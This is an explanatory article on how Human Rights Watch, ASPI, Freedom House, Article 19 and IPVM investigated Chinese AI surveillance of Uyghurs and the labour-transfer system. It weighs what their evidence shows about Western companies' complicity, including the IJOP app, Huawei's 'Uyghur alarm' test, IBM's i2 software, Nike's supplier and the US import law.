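# Human-rights organizations on Chinese AI surveillance and Western complicity

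## The five organizations and what they mean by complicity

Police in China use cameras, face recognition, phone searches and linked databases to watch the population. The surveillance is most intensive in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. Between 2018 and 2021, five organizations outside China published investigations of this surveillance, the companies that supply it and the wider system of control around it. The five were Human Rights Watch, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Freedom House, Article 19 and IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance. People arguing over whether the West should cooperate with China on AI still cite these investigations.

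People cite the five organizations to answer whether an outsider who deals with Chinese institutions becomes party to the surveillance. This is usually called complicity, which means involvement in another party's abuse by contributing to it, being linked to it or benefiting from it. The dealings range from trade and investment to joint research and official or expert talks. Most of the five organizations' evidence concerns particular apps, cameras, factories and markets, and others have since applied it to quite different kinds of dealings.

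### Xinjiang since 2016

In 2014 the Chinese government began a security drive in Xinjiang that it calls the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism. The campaign became much harsher from late 2016, after Chen Quanguo moved from Tibet to become Xinjiang's party secretary. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch described mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and limits on movement and worship among 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Officials took DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. They also fed personal data into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that flags people for investigation.

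Estimates of the number detained vary with what they measure. Human Rights Watch relied on outside estimates that the "political education" camps held up to one million people in 2019. *Uyghurs for sale* (Xu, Cave and colleagues, 2020), a report for ASPI, gives a running total of more than a million people who had disappeared into the camps since 2017. Both figures are estimates because the government has published no detention total. Officials said at the time that all the "trainees" in what they called vocational training had graduated.

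Beijing's justification is counter-terrorism. It says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism, and points to attacks such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In a March 2019 white paper, it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Some of the violence is undisputed. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that an armed group, the Turkistan Islamic Party, had claimed responsibility for attacks in Urumqi and Beijing, and that some Uyghurs had joined armed groups in Syria. It objected to the breadth of the response. Chinese law treats "abnormal" beards as a sign of extremism, and many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the IJOP singles out have no clear link to terrorism.

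The UN human rights office began its own inquiry after receiving serious allegations from late 2017 onwards (OHCHR, 2022). It published its assessment on 31 August 2022, minutes before the High Commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, left the post. The evidence included interviews with 26 former detainees, according to CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022), a summary by a religious-freedom charity. The office found severe and discriminatory restrictions on a wide range of rights and concluded that these "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity", as quoted in ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by a Geneva rights group. The office chose the word "may" because it is not a court. It addressed recommendations to businesses as well as states, which Human Rights Watch (2022) immediately highlighted.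 Beijing rejected the assessment as disinformation.

Detention has continued. In June 2026 SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) described expanding facilities thought to hold hundreds of thousands of people. That November Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* (2026) relayed a Radio Free Asia report that Rahile, 23, had died in a women's prison during a 12-year sentence. Four years after the UN assessment, Chinese Human Rights Defenders complained in *China* (2026) that Chinese officials had faced no serious scrutiny at the UN. Fewer people are now collecting evidence. The Japan Times (2025) reported that dozens of groups that monitor rights in China laid off staff after the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025.

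### Who the five are

Human Rights Watch is a New York rights group with staff in more than 40 countries. It accepts no government money and is funded by private donors and foundations, so the aid freeze did not directly affect its budget. Its researchers traditionally interview victims and witnesses, then press governments to act. For the 2019 report, they also obtained a copy of the IJOP's mobile app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They never logged in to the live system, so the evidence is strong on what officers had to collect but weaker on what the central computers did with it, a limit that Human Rights Watch stated. The group was still publishing on Xinjiang in late 2026.

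Article 19, based in London, is named after the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its funders are governments and foundations, including Sweden's aid agency. Its staff typically assess a law or a technology against international human rights standards and recommend changes to legislators. It has contributed to this debate mainly through a 2021 study of the Chinese market for emotion recognition, software that claims to infer a person's feelings from face, voice or body signals. It continued that work with a 2024 report on Chinese digital infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific.

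Freedom House, founded in 1941, combines research, advocacy and emergency aid to activists. It is best known for its country scores. For *Freedom on the Net*, an annual survey of 72 countries, researchers answer a fixed set of questions about each country, and the answers add up to a score. The scores are useful for comparing countries but less useful for assessing any single piece of equipment. The 2018 edition made the term "digital authoritarianism", meaning a state's use of digital technology to censor, watch and control people, central to the argument about Chinese exports.

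For years the US government supplied most of Freedom House's income. By the organization's own account, the 2025 freeze ended more than 80 percent of its programmes. The State Department cancelled a grant that had covered half the budget of *Freedom on the Net*. The China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protest in China, went offline for several months and returned in June 2025, funded by individual donations. Official notices collected in LayoffTracker's *Freedom House Inc layoffs in 2025* cover 106 workers in Washington. In 2026 Freedom House is smaller and is appealing for private money.

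Of the five organizations, ASPI has the closest ties to a government. The Australian government set it up in 2001 to provide independent advice on defence and strategy, and still owns it outright. The defence minister appoints its council, which includes a nominee of the opposition leader. Its China researchers use open sources: Chinese-language documents, satellite images, academic research and press reports. Outsiders can often check this evidence, but it seldom shows what happens inside a building.

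Critics of ASPI usually begin with its funders. In 2019–20, theTV year in which it published *Uyghurs for sale*, the institute's income was A$11.4 million (ASPI, 2021). The Australian defence department's core grant made up 35 percent. US government bodies provided about A$1.37 million, or 12 percent, some of it for projects on Chinese technology companies and on universities with defence links. Britain's Foreign Office paid A$18,334 towards *Uyghurs for sale*. China's foreign ministry accuses the institute of fabricating lies, and in March 2025 it cited the institute's loss of US funding as proof of who had been paying for them, according to *Australian anti-China think tank decried* (Zhao, 2025) in the state-run China Daily.

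The accounts support a narrower worry, that government money can influence which countries a think tank studies. It is harder to show that funders dictated the findings, because Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Microsoft also paid ASPI that year, and Xu and colleagues listed Amazon, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the brands with ties to Uyghur labour.

Capital Brief reported that ASPI suspended some China research when the State Department paused its grants during the aid freeze. Saving Seafood (2025), relying on the Wall Street Journal, put the loss at US$1.2 million from USAID, the American aid agency. However, ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) lists only State Department projects among its US government funding for the year to June 2025. The three projects were worth about A$0.79 million in all, while ASPI's total income was A$14.3 million. The institute still had 66 staff.

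Decisions in Canberra may now matter more to ASPI. The Australian government stopped paying for its Washington office after mid-2025, and in September 2026 opened a A$59 million, five-year competitive programme to replace the defence department's existing grants to think tanks, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Government announces strategic policy program* (2026). Opinion of ASPI in Australia is mixed. In *What are think tanks for?*, a podcast recorded in October 2026, Lim credited it with important research and noted the controversy over its partisanship and independence.

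Unlike the other four organizations, IPVM is a business, and its readers mostly work in the security industry. John Honovich founded it in 2008 with his own money and refused advertising because he had concluded that advertisers had bought the rest of the trade press. McLaughlin (2022) reported in *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* that IPVM had about 25 employees, more than 15,000 subscribers and a test hall in Pennsylvania with some 600 cameras. Its staff test equipment and search for company files, user guides and tenders, and they often share what they find with large newspapers. In this way they uncovered a Huawei document on a "Uyghur alarm", a camera-software function that classifies a face as Uyghur and sends an alert.

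IPVM accepts no sponsorship or consulting fees from manufacturers, but it does take sides. Honovich told McLaughlin that nobody can "both sides" the use of surveillance technology in Xinjiang, and one of his researchers helped a former detainee and his family travel from Kyrgyzstan to Turkey. Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, asked congressional ethics officials to investigate IPVM for possible breaches of lobbying-disclosure rules. The complaint concerned IPVM's conduct in Washington and doesn't affect whether a particular user guide is genuine.

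### Causing, contributing and being linked

Human Rights Watch takes its standard for companies from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not a treaty, and no court enforces them as such. Companies should respect human rights, avoid complicity in abuses and help to remedy harm for which they are responsible. They should also carry out human rights due diligence: checks by which an organization finds, prevents and accounts for harm linked to its dealings. How much a company must do depends on its relation to the harm. The UN human rights office illustrated the three possible relations in a 2012 guide:

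- A company causes harm when its own conduct produces it. A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers of one race is an example.
- A company contributes to harm when its conduct helps or encourages someone else to do it. An internet company does this if it hands user data to a government that uses the data to prosecute dissidents.
- A company is directly linked to harm when the harm comes through a business relationship, without any contribution of its own. This is the position of a clothing retailer whose supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery to child workers.

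A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution, use its influence over the other party and share in the remedy. A company that is only directly linked to the harm has no duty to pay for the remedy, but it should use whatever influence it has and consider ending the relationship if that fails. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, described a continuum between the last two categories, so a company that is linked to harm, learns of it and does nothing may come to be contributing to it.

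In Xinjiang, the scheme distinguishes between cases that are all called complicity. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police while the police were building facilities to process residents' samples. Human Rights Watch inferred from this that foreign technology helped support the abuses. It is reasonable to call the sale a contribution because the police were the customer, although its report does not trace any resident's sample to one of those machines. The company announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling to and servicing the Xinjiang police.

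In *Uyghurs for sale*, Xu and colleagues wrote that 83 foreign and Chinese companies were "directly or indirectly benefiting", "possibly unknowingly", from potentially abusive labour transfers, state programmes that move workers from Xinjiang to assigned jobs. They drew on published supplier lists, press reports and the factories' own claims about their customers. Adidas, Bosch and Panasonic replied that they had no direct contracts with the suppliers, but no brand could rule out a link further down the chain. For many of the brands, this amounts to a possible direct link to the harm, which is a good reason for the due diligence that the researchers demanded. Citing the list as 83 companies that use forced labour overstates the finding, because it accuses all of them of causing the harm.

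The principles are also narrower than the debate, since they concern states and businesses and contain no specific rules for a university laboratory or a meeting of AI experts. Human Rights Watch went somewhat further, asking governments to keep state-run institutions, including universities, from engaging with the Xinjiang police and with technology companies linked to the abuses there. This request was limited to particular partners and fell well short of a call to end all dealings with Chinese institutions.

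### Material support and legitimation

The claim that engagement makes outsiders complicit contains two separate accusations. The first, material support, is that engagement gives the surveillance system goods, money or knowledge that it uses. The second, legitimation, is that engagement makes the surveillance, or the people who run it, appear acceptable, even if it supplies nothing.

Evidence of material support should show that the item or skill reached a body involved in surveillance and that the body used it. How much the supply mattered depends partly on whether the police could easily have got the same thing elsewhere, since a chip or published algorithm with many substitutes adds less than a scarce instrument. Contracts, shipping records, tender documents and software code are the right kind of proof, and Human Rights Watch, ASPI and IPVM are good at finding them.

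A critic who alleges legitimation has to say who came to see the surveillance as more acceptable, and how anyone could tell. Useful evidence would include state media presenting a foreign visit as approval, officials citing a partnership to deflect criticism, or governments softening their position after a meeting. A procurement notice is not evidence of any of these. An organizer who shows that a conference transferred no technology has answered the first accusation but not the charge of legitimation.

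One collaboration can raise questions about both the knowledge supplied and the respectability conferred. In 2014 a Yale geneticist shared DNA samples with a researcher at China's Ministry of Public Security, and according to Human Rights Watch the work enabled the ministry to identify Uyghurs from their genetic material. Records of the samples and the resulting methods could confirm or refute that claim. The samples cannot show whether the link with Yale also gave the ministry's scientists a respectability they would otherwise have lacked, because that depends on how other scientists, journals and officials regarded them.

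## How police software and cameras single out Uyghurs

The police in Xinjiang use two different kinds of technology to pick out Uyghurs. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) compares records about everyone in the region and flags people whose behaviour or relationships break a rule. Uyghur alarms classify faces by ethnicity. Most of the public evidence on the IJOP comes from Human Rights Watch, and much of the evidence on the alarms comes from IPVM. People often confuse the two technologies, particularly when writing about Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company named in both investigations.

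### Inside the police app

Officers use the IJOP app to send information to the central system and receive orders from it. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the version published on 20 November 2017. Later that year, Cure53 reverse engineered the app, working out how it operates from its code and data. The researchers recreated many of the screens that officers see and read the source code for pages that would not load. A person familiar with the app recognized the screenshots. A copyright notice and a matching digital certificate identified the developer as a company that then belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. Another CETC subsidiary supplied the IJOP itself, according to procurement notices.

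The researchers had no password and no connection to the servers, so they had, in effect, only blank forms. They could not tell how many people the system flagged or how accurate it was. Human Rights Watch called the central system "largely a black box" and could not establish how the software detected that somebody was using another person's phone, or whether the IJOP exchanged data with police systems elsewhere in China. One menu suggests that it did not, because officers tracing a missing person could answer that the person had left Xinjiang, which a connected system would already have recorded.

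### From sensor to detention

Some of the data comes from machines, such as cameras (some with face recognition or night vision) and "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints have "data doors", which secretly copy the identifiers of a passer-by's phone. Officials collect the rest. Xinjiang has sent 200,000 of them to visit households since 2014, and the app prompts its users to enter details such as height, blood type, religious status, bank account and relatives. The system links the information to the person's national identity number.

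When the system finds something irregular in the records, it sends an officer an "investigative mission" describing the person and the problem, such as a phone that has gone "off-grid", unusually high electricity use or a relative who has stayed abroad too long. The officer questions the person or the family, sometimes searches a phone, and returns a feedback form stating whether the case needs further police investigation. When the system recognizes a wanted person at a checkpoint, the code allows three responses: collect information, hold for interrogation or arrest immediately. In other cases, officials weigh the system's flag against other information about the person, and send some people to political education camps.

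One form lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams, people who have made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others include people who have returned from abroad, have more children than the rules allow, have given up their smartphones or seldom use the front door. The last type is "other". A separate list names 51 network tools as suspicious, mostly foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber, along with virtual private networks, which people use to get round internet censorship. Chinese law does not make it a crime for individuals to use any of these. One woman told Human Rights Watch that officers found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and demanded a receipt to show that the phone had come with the app installed. She sent the receipt, and shortly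 afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

Apart from the religious categories, most of the app's criteria for suspicion are ethnically neutral, and the IJOP appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. The discrimination comes partly from rules that penalize Muslim practice and foreign ties, and partly from officials' decisions about whom to detain. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, Kang (2025) reported that administrators also often graded residents on a 100-point scale, deducting points for a beard, for being aged 15 to 55 or just for being Uyghur.

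### A rule about cars

Since July 2016, Xinjiang has been fitting petrol stations with equipment that reads number plates, and drivers must swipe their identity cards before they fill up. The system can then check whether the driver is the car's registered owner. If not, as when a man borrows his brother's car, it sends an officer an alert about a mismatch between person and vehicle. The officer finds out why, picks a reason from a menu (borrowed, bought or sold, rented, hired, other) and records whether the case is suspicious.

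The rule itself needs no AI, although a camera may use AI to read the plate. Human Rights Watch wrote that much of the IJOP appeared to work through simple conditional statements of this kind, "if a, then b", and might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. It was unclear how far the central system used big-data algorithms. Citing the 2019 report as proof that AI selects people for detention therefore overstates its findings. In 2017 CETC and the Xinjiang police set up a laboratory in Urumqi, and its list of research topics suggests that the police hoped to predict behaviour from phone and checkpoint data, but the researchers did not find a working system of that sort.

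Kang later found similar evidence in a leaked copy of software by Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, and in interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. The software compiled dossiers and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, computed risk scores and decided whom to detain. The technology was often unreliable. Engineers rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people in the high-risk category, and cameras often misidentified passers-by. Superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie". Kang identified Landasoft's software as the basis of the IJOP, whereas the procurement notices name the CETC subsidiary as supplier. Both may be right, since a main contractor can use another company's software, but neither account explains how the two companies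 divided the work.

### The Aksu list

The app reveals what could trigger a flag, but not what happened to the people flagged. A leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees" provides some of that information. It names over 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018, and gives the date of each detention, the reason for it and the batch in which the IJOP picked out the person. An anonymous source in Xinjiang passed the list to Radio Free Asia, which shared it with researchers in August 2020. *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), published by Human Rights Watch that December, presents their analysis.

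Uyghurs abroad recognized the names of 18 immediate family members on the list. It also contains 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 of which led to WeChat accounts, and most of those accounts appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Only two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official blacklist, and a search of court verdicts for 20 people with listed crimes found nothing, although the verdict database is far from complete. The most persuasive check involved the entry for one woman, "Ms. T", which recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister, who said that police had asked Ms. T about her around the time of the detention.

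Officials cited terrorism or extremism in only about 10 percent of the detentions on the list, and did not accuse those detainees of violence. Other reasons included using a file-sharing app, visiting another part of China and being "born after the 1980s".

The list ties flags to the detention of particular people, which the app could not do. But it contains only detainees, so it doesn't show how many flagged people remained free. Leaked documents cited by Kang suggest that flagged people were likely to be detained at the peak of the crackdown. In one week of 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that arrest quotas had led officers to seize drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, then accuse them of extremism. The official said that exhausted staff later asked leading questions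 and filled in the forms so that people passed. Whether a flagged person was sent to a camp or faced only a few minutes of paperwork could therefore depend on when the flag came and who handled it.

Besides using IJOP data to detain people, officials have used it to vet applicants for police jobs and, in Turpan, to choose politically reliable people for labour transfers.

### The Face++ correction

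When first published in May 2019, Human Rights Watch's report on the app stated that officers used Face++, Megvii's face-recognition software, to check faces against identity photos. The report also included Megvii's denial of any relationship with the IJOP. On 27 May Megvii wrote again to say that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code. Further analysis supported Megvii's claim. The Face++ code was in the log-in function, did not work, and had no connection to the screens that police would use. Any developer could get such code from a public platform, and developers often leave dead code in an app.

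The correction, which also appears in Human Rights Watch's *Corrections*, stated that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app that the researchers examined, and thanked Megvii's public relations firm for pointing out the mistake. Dai reported the change in the South China Morning Post in June 2019, in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*. Human Rights Watch removed Face++ from the companies named in its recommendations, but maintained that the recommendations applied to any company supplying public-security technology in Xinjiang. It withdrew only the claim that Megvii's software compared faces with identity photos. It kept its finding that the app could make this comparison, along with its findings about the person types, the missions and the data collection.

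Copies of the uncorrected edition are still online, and both editions are dated May 2019. They are easiest to tell apart by the recommendations, where Human Rights Watch originally listed Face++ between Baidu and Hikvision. The corrected edition also has a page headed "Correction".

### The Huawei test

Eighteen months later, the trade publication IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) revealed a test report, dated 8 January 2018, that also named Megvii. Huawei had marked the report confidential but left it on its European website, where anyone could find it through Google. The two companies had tested whether Megvii's face-recognition software worked with Huawei's servers, storage and cameras. Huawei verified dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert". The software passed that test and another of whether it could determine ethnicity from a face.

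The pass proves that Megvii's software had a function for picking out Uyghurs by January 2018, and that people at Huawei knew about it, because they had tested it. It does not prove that the function was accurate, since software can pass a compatibility test even if it often mistakes other people for Uyghurs. It also does not prove that a police force bought the function, switched it on or detained anyone because of it. IPVM noted that the document mentions no place of deployment. Its conclusion that companies like these are "deeply implicated in Uyghur repression" depends on further evidence, including its finding that a dozen police departments used Uyghur recognition. Some politicians went much further. The US senator Ben Sasse declared that Huawei was working to send Uyghurs to "torture camps", a claim that a compatibility test could not prove.

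Procurement records come closer to showing actual use. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report for the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, argued that such records document the state's own purchasing decisions. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, counted 346,298 records in that report, 112,077 of them from Xinjiang. Among its official terms they singled out "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm" (the Han are China's ethnic majority). The phrase suggests that Chinese authorities have been interested in alarms triggered by ethnicity, but it does not by itself identify a supplier or show that an alarm worked. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which examined some 76,000 procurement notices from across China, described the coordination of police equipment as "partial at best" and its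 efficacy as uncertain.

Huawei told IPVM that the document was "simply a test and it has not seen real-world application". Asked how it could be certain, Huawei later sent a longer statement that did not answer the question. The statement said Huawei does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. Megvii said its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the story "purely slander" and said face recognition in China does not target any ethnic group. The ministry's reply is the least convincing, because Huawei had already acknowledged the test. Huawei's denial of deployment is harder to judge, because the company offered no evidence and the test report does not show whether the system was deployed.

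This is consistent with the 2019 correction, which concerned code in one version of a phone app, because the Huawei document concerns separate video software running on servers. Megvii could have built a Uyghur alarm without having had anything to do with the app, so the alarm does not support the earlier claim about Face++.

### Foreign chips, DNA and software

The system in the Huawei test ran on Tesla P4 chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia, which the testers praised for speeding up deep learning. Unlike the rule about cars, this system used AI to pick people out. IPVM could not say whether Nvidia knew about this use of its chips, which were freely available. In a 2017 blog post, since deleted, Nvidia wrote that the P4 made Huawei's video product 22 times faster. Nvidia therefore knew that Huawei used the chips to process video, but the post doesn't show that it knew about the alarm.

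Nvidia told Kang in 2025 that it does not make surveillance systems or work with police in China, but it did not address the past, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that he had no personal knowledge of the re-education camps, according to *Jensen Huang's Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs* (2026) in Kashgar Times, a newsletter hostile to the company.

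Police can link DNA records and IJOP data to the same identity numbers. The Xinjiang police bought DNA sequencers made by Thermo Fisher, which announced in 2019 that it would stop selling to them. According to the Associated Press, the company ended its sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024. Its website described DNA kits for the Chinese police as "designed" for the country's population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans", until reporters asked about the wording in August 2025. Thermo Fisher replied that the kits cannot distinguish specific ethnic groups.

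That may be true of the kits alone, but a laboratory can infer ancestry by comparing their results with DNA from known populations. The samples a Yale geneticist shared with a police researcher in 2014 may therefore have mattered more than any single machine. Human Rights Watch took the Yale case from a New York Times article and did not investigate it independently.

The best-documented link between a Western product and the IJOP is i2, policing software that IBM acquired in 2011. Landasoft began as a reseller of i2 to the Chinese police, then released its own product and signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in 2015. In an email that Kang obtained, a Landasoft manager wrote, "The platform is developed based on i2." The Associated Press' *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police state* explains that reporters authenticated the leak by searching phone numbers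 and comparing the material with public records. IBM said that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has prohibited sales to the Xinjiang and Tibet police since 2015, and has no record of any sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police. If so, i2 shaped the IJOP even though IBM sold nothing for it.

Other companies' links to the police varied widely, as did their replies:

| Company | What the Associated Press reported | Reply |
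|---|---|---|
| Dell | Promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" for Chinese police in 2019, together with a Chinese surveillance company | It conducts "rigorous due diligence" on export controls |
| Intel | Partnered with a fingerprint company that sold to the Xinjiang police | It has had no technical engagement with that company since 2024 |
| Amazon Web Services | Landasoft opened a cloud account in 2018 | Landasoft's use was small and short-lived, and had nothing to do with the crackdown software |
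| Microsoft | Landasoft opened a cloud account in 2018 | Landasoft signed up through a self-service portal, which Microsoft retired in 2021 |
| Oracle | Police systems in Xinjiang used its software | No comment on the record |

Kang concluded from cases like these that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. The i2 emails support this conclusion better than the sales of hard drives and walkie-talkies that the investigation also covered, since police anywhere can buy those products from many suppliers. The Xinjiang government replied that it uses surveillance to prevent crime and terrorism and targets no ethnic group. Engineers who had worked on the systems said that foreign software was irreplaceable at the time because it performed better and was compatible with what the police already had. The flow of American technology slowed considerably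 from 2019, after sanctions, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of it.

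## Factory transfers, emotion recognition and exported surveillance

The charge of complicity extends well beyond the Xinjiang police and their suppliers. ASPI traced Uyghur workers to factories across China, and Article 19 studied companies that sell emotion recognition. Freedom House counted the governments that had bought Chinese surveillance systems or sent officials to Chinese training courses.

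### Workers, factories and brands

In *Uyghurs for sale*, Xu and colleagues estimated that labour transfers moved more than 80,000 people out of Xinjiang between 2017 and 2019. They added a state media figure of 20,859 for 2017 to their own estimates of about 28,000 for 2018 and 32,000 for 2019. They called the total conservative, but it could be too high because it depends on announcements by officials who had targets to meet and money to earn. Organizers received 300 yuan (about US$43) for each worker sent outside Xinjiang and 20 yuan for each worker moved within it. Factories received 5,000 yuan for each worker they took on a three-year contract.

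The researchers used Chinese government notices, company websites and local news to identify 27 factories in nine provinces that had taken such workers since 2017. In February 2018, for example, the clothing company Haoyuanpeng brought 63 "graduates" of a vocational school in Xinjiang to its factory in Anhui, in eastern China. Satellite images show fences around the school's dormitories and a teaching building. The researchers concluded from these images and official documents that the school had operated as a camp since 2017.

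The links between these factories and the 83 brands vary greatly in strength. O-Film, which reportedly took 700 Uyghurs in 2017, was on Apple's own supplier list. Cisco is included because the parent company of a factory in Hubei named Cisco as an end customer on its website. The total is also slightly uncertain, since a second list in the same report adds Marks & Spencer, for a total of 84.

### From Hotan to Nike

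One of the shortest chains runs through Qingdao Taekwang Shoes, a South Korean-owned factory in the eastern province of Shandong. Nike is its main customer and buys more than seven million pairs of shoes a year. According to a local government press release, 9,800 Uyghurs had gone to work there since 2007, so the transfers began a decade before the mass detentions. In January 2020 the factory employed about 600 people from Xinjiang, mostly Uyghur women from Hotan and Kashgar. They made shoes by day and attended a night school, where they studied Mandarin, sang the national anthem and received "patriotic education".

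Much of what is known about their conditions comes from a Washington Post journalist who visited the site. Photographs showed watchtowers and razor wire. The women could walk in the surrounding streets, but police at a side gate monitored them with face-recognition cameras. They could not go home for holidays. The workers were too afraid to talk, but local residents told the journalist that the women had not come freely. By contrast, a published letter from 130 of the workers thanks the Hotan government for jobs that paid 2,850 yuan a month. Xu and colleagues could not verify the wages or the letter.

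Nike (2020) replied in March that Taekwang had stopped recruiting from Xinjiang in 2019 and was taking advice on how to end the remaining contracts. By July, all the Uyghur workers had gone home, according to Radio Free Asia's *Nike Says China-based Supplier Sent All Uyghur Workers Home*. Nike added that Taekwang had produced documents indicating that employees could leave whenever they wished. Nike's *XUAR Statement* (2024) cites an independent audit that found no workers from Xinjiang remained at the factory.

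This ended Nike's link to the transfers, but it may not have helped the women. Xu and colleagues had warned companies against a "knee-jerk rejection" of Uyghur labour, and especially against returning workers to Xinjiang against their will. They wanted companies to start with independent audits, then press the factory and seek a remedy for any harm, and end the relationship only if that failed. An audit of an empty dormitory cannot show whether the women chose to leave or what happened to them afterwards.

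Nike also said that ASPI had wrongly linked it to three other suppliers, including Haoyuanpeng. The evidence for the Haoyuanpeng link was the company's own website, which advertised partnerships with Nike, Adidas, Puma and Fila, and factories have a reason to exaggerate their ties to famous brands.

Abercrombie & Fitch told its vendors to drop the suppliers concerned, and Lacoste agreed to end all dealings with those implicated. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects companies' replies to such allegations, invited Apple, Esprit and Fila to respond, but they did not.

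### Minders, a database and an app

The government assigns one minder to every 50 Uyghur workers, and security staff also watch the workers. Xu and colleagues also found a provincial government document describing a central database that Xinjiang's labour department developed and 100 specialists maintain. It holds each worker's medical, ideological and employment details. Some of the information comes from social welfare cards, a WeChat group and a smartphone app that tracks workers' movements and activities.

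The database resembles a personnel file with location tracking, and nothing in this description requires AI. Much of the coercion comes from people. A Uyghur sent to Fujian told Bitter Winter, a religious-freedom organization, that police regularly searched the dormitories and checked phones for religious content. Some local governments in Xinjiang send officials to watch workers' families, so workers who cause trouble have reason to fear for their relatives.

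### Whether the workers could refuse

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they were "unable to confirm that all employment transfers from Xinjiang are forced". They based their argument on the best-documented cases, where conditions matched several of the International Labour Organization's 11 indicators of forced labour, including threats, isolation and restricted movement. For other factories, they had little information beyond the number of workers. They wrote that it was unclear how Uyghurs were treated at Foxconn's plant in Zhengzhou, which reportedly makes half of the world's iPhones.

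Chinese state media describe the transfers as voluntary and well paid. Even if the wages are real, consent means little when a person who refuses may be detained. Uyghurs who later left China said that while working in the factories they constantly feared being sent back to a camp. Some workers probably wanted the money, but the documents do not distinguish them from those who went because they were afraid.

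*An obliteration of ASPI's 'Uyghurs For Sale' report* (James, 2022), published in an Australian political party's newsletter, argued that none of ASPI's specific allegations survived legal or evidentiary scrutiny. This is too sweeping for cases like the Anhui transfer, where official documents and satellite images both point to a camp. However, a court would normally want evidence about a particular worker, which ASPI rarely had. Other critics point to ASPI's government funding, but that does not make the Chinese documents ASPI cites false.

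### The American import law

The US Congress reversed the burden of proof because individual cases are difficult to prove. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which President Biden signed in December 2021, took effect in June 2022. According to *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026), by the law firm Covington, customs officers must presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government blacklist called the Entity List. To get detained goods released, an importer must show that the law does not apply or overcome the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence". Few importers overcome the presumption, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

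A factory elsewhere in China that uses transferred workers but no Xinjiang materials falls under the presumption only if it or one of its suppliers is on the list. When the US government added 43 companies in August 2026, it cited labour transfers for only four. It listed 41 for obtaining materials from Xinjiang or from state labour schemes, with two companies in both groups, according to Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026). That round of listings therefore targeted Xinjiang's metals, cotton and tomatoes more than the kind of transfer ASPI described.

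The law has changed what Americans buy. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites BBC tests of tomato paste sold as Italian. Some tins in Britain and the EU contained tomatoes from China, but none of those tested in the United States did. Xinjiang's share of global capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to 24.8 percent in 2025. The leading Chinese solar panel manufacturers now run separate production lines for the American market, using polysilicon from outside China, but they can still sell Xinjiang material elsewhere.

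There is much less evidence that the law has improved workers' lives. In January 2026 UN-appointed experts were still warning of a "persistent pattern" of alleged state-imposed forced labour, according to The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved the Uyghur Forced Labor Law*.

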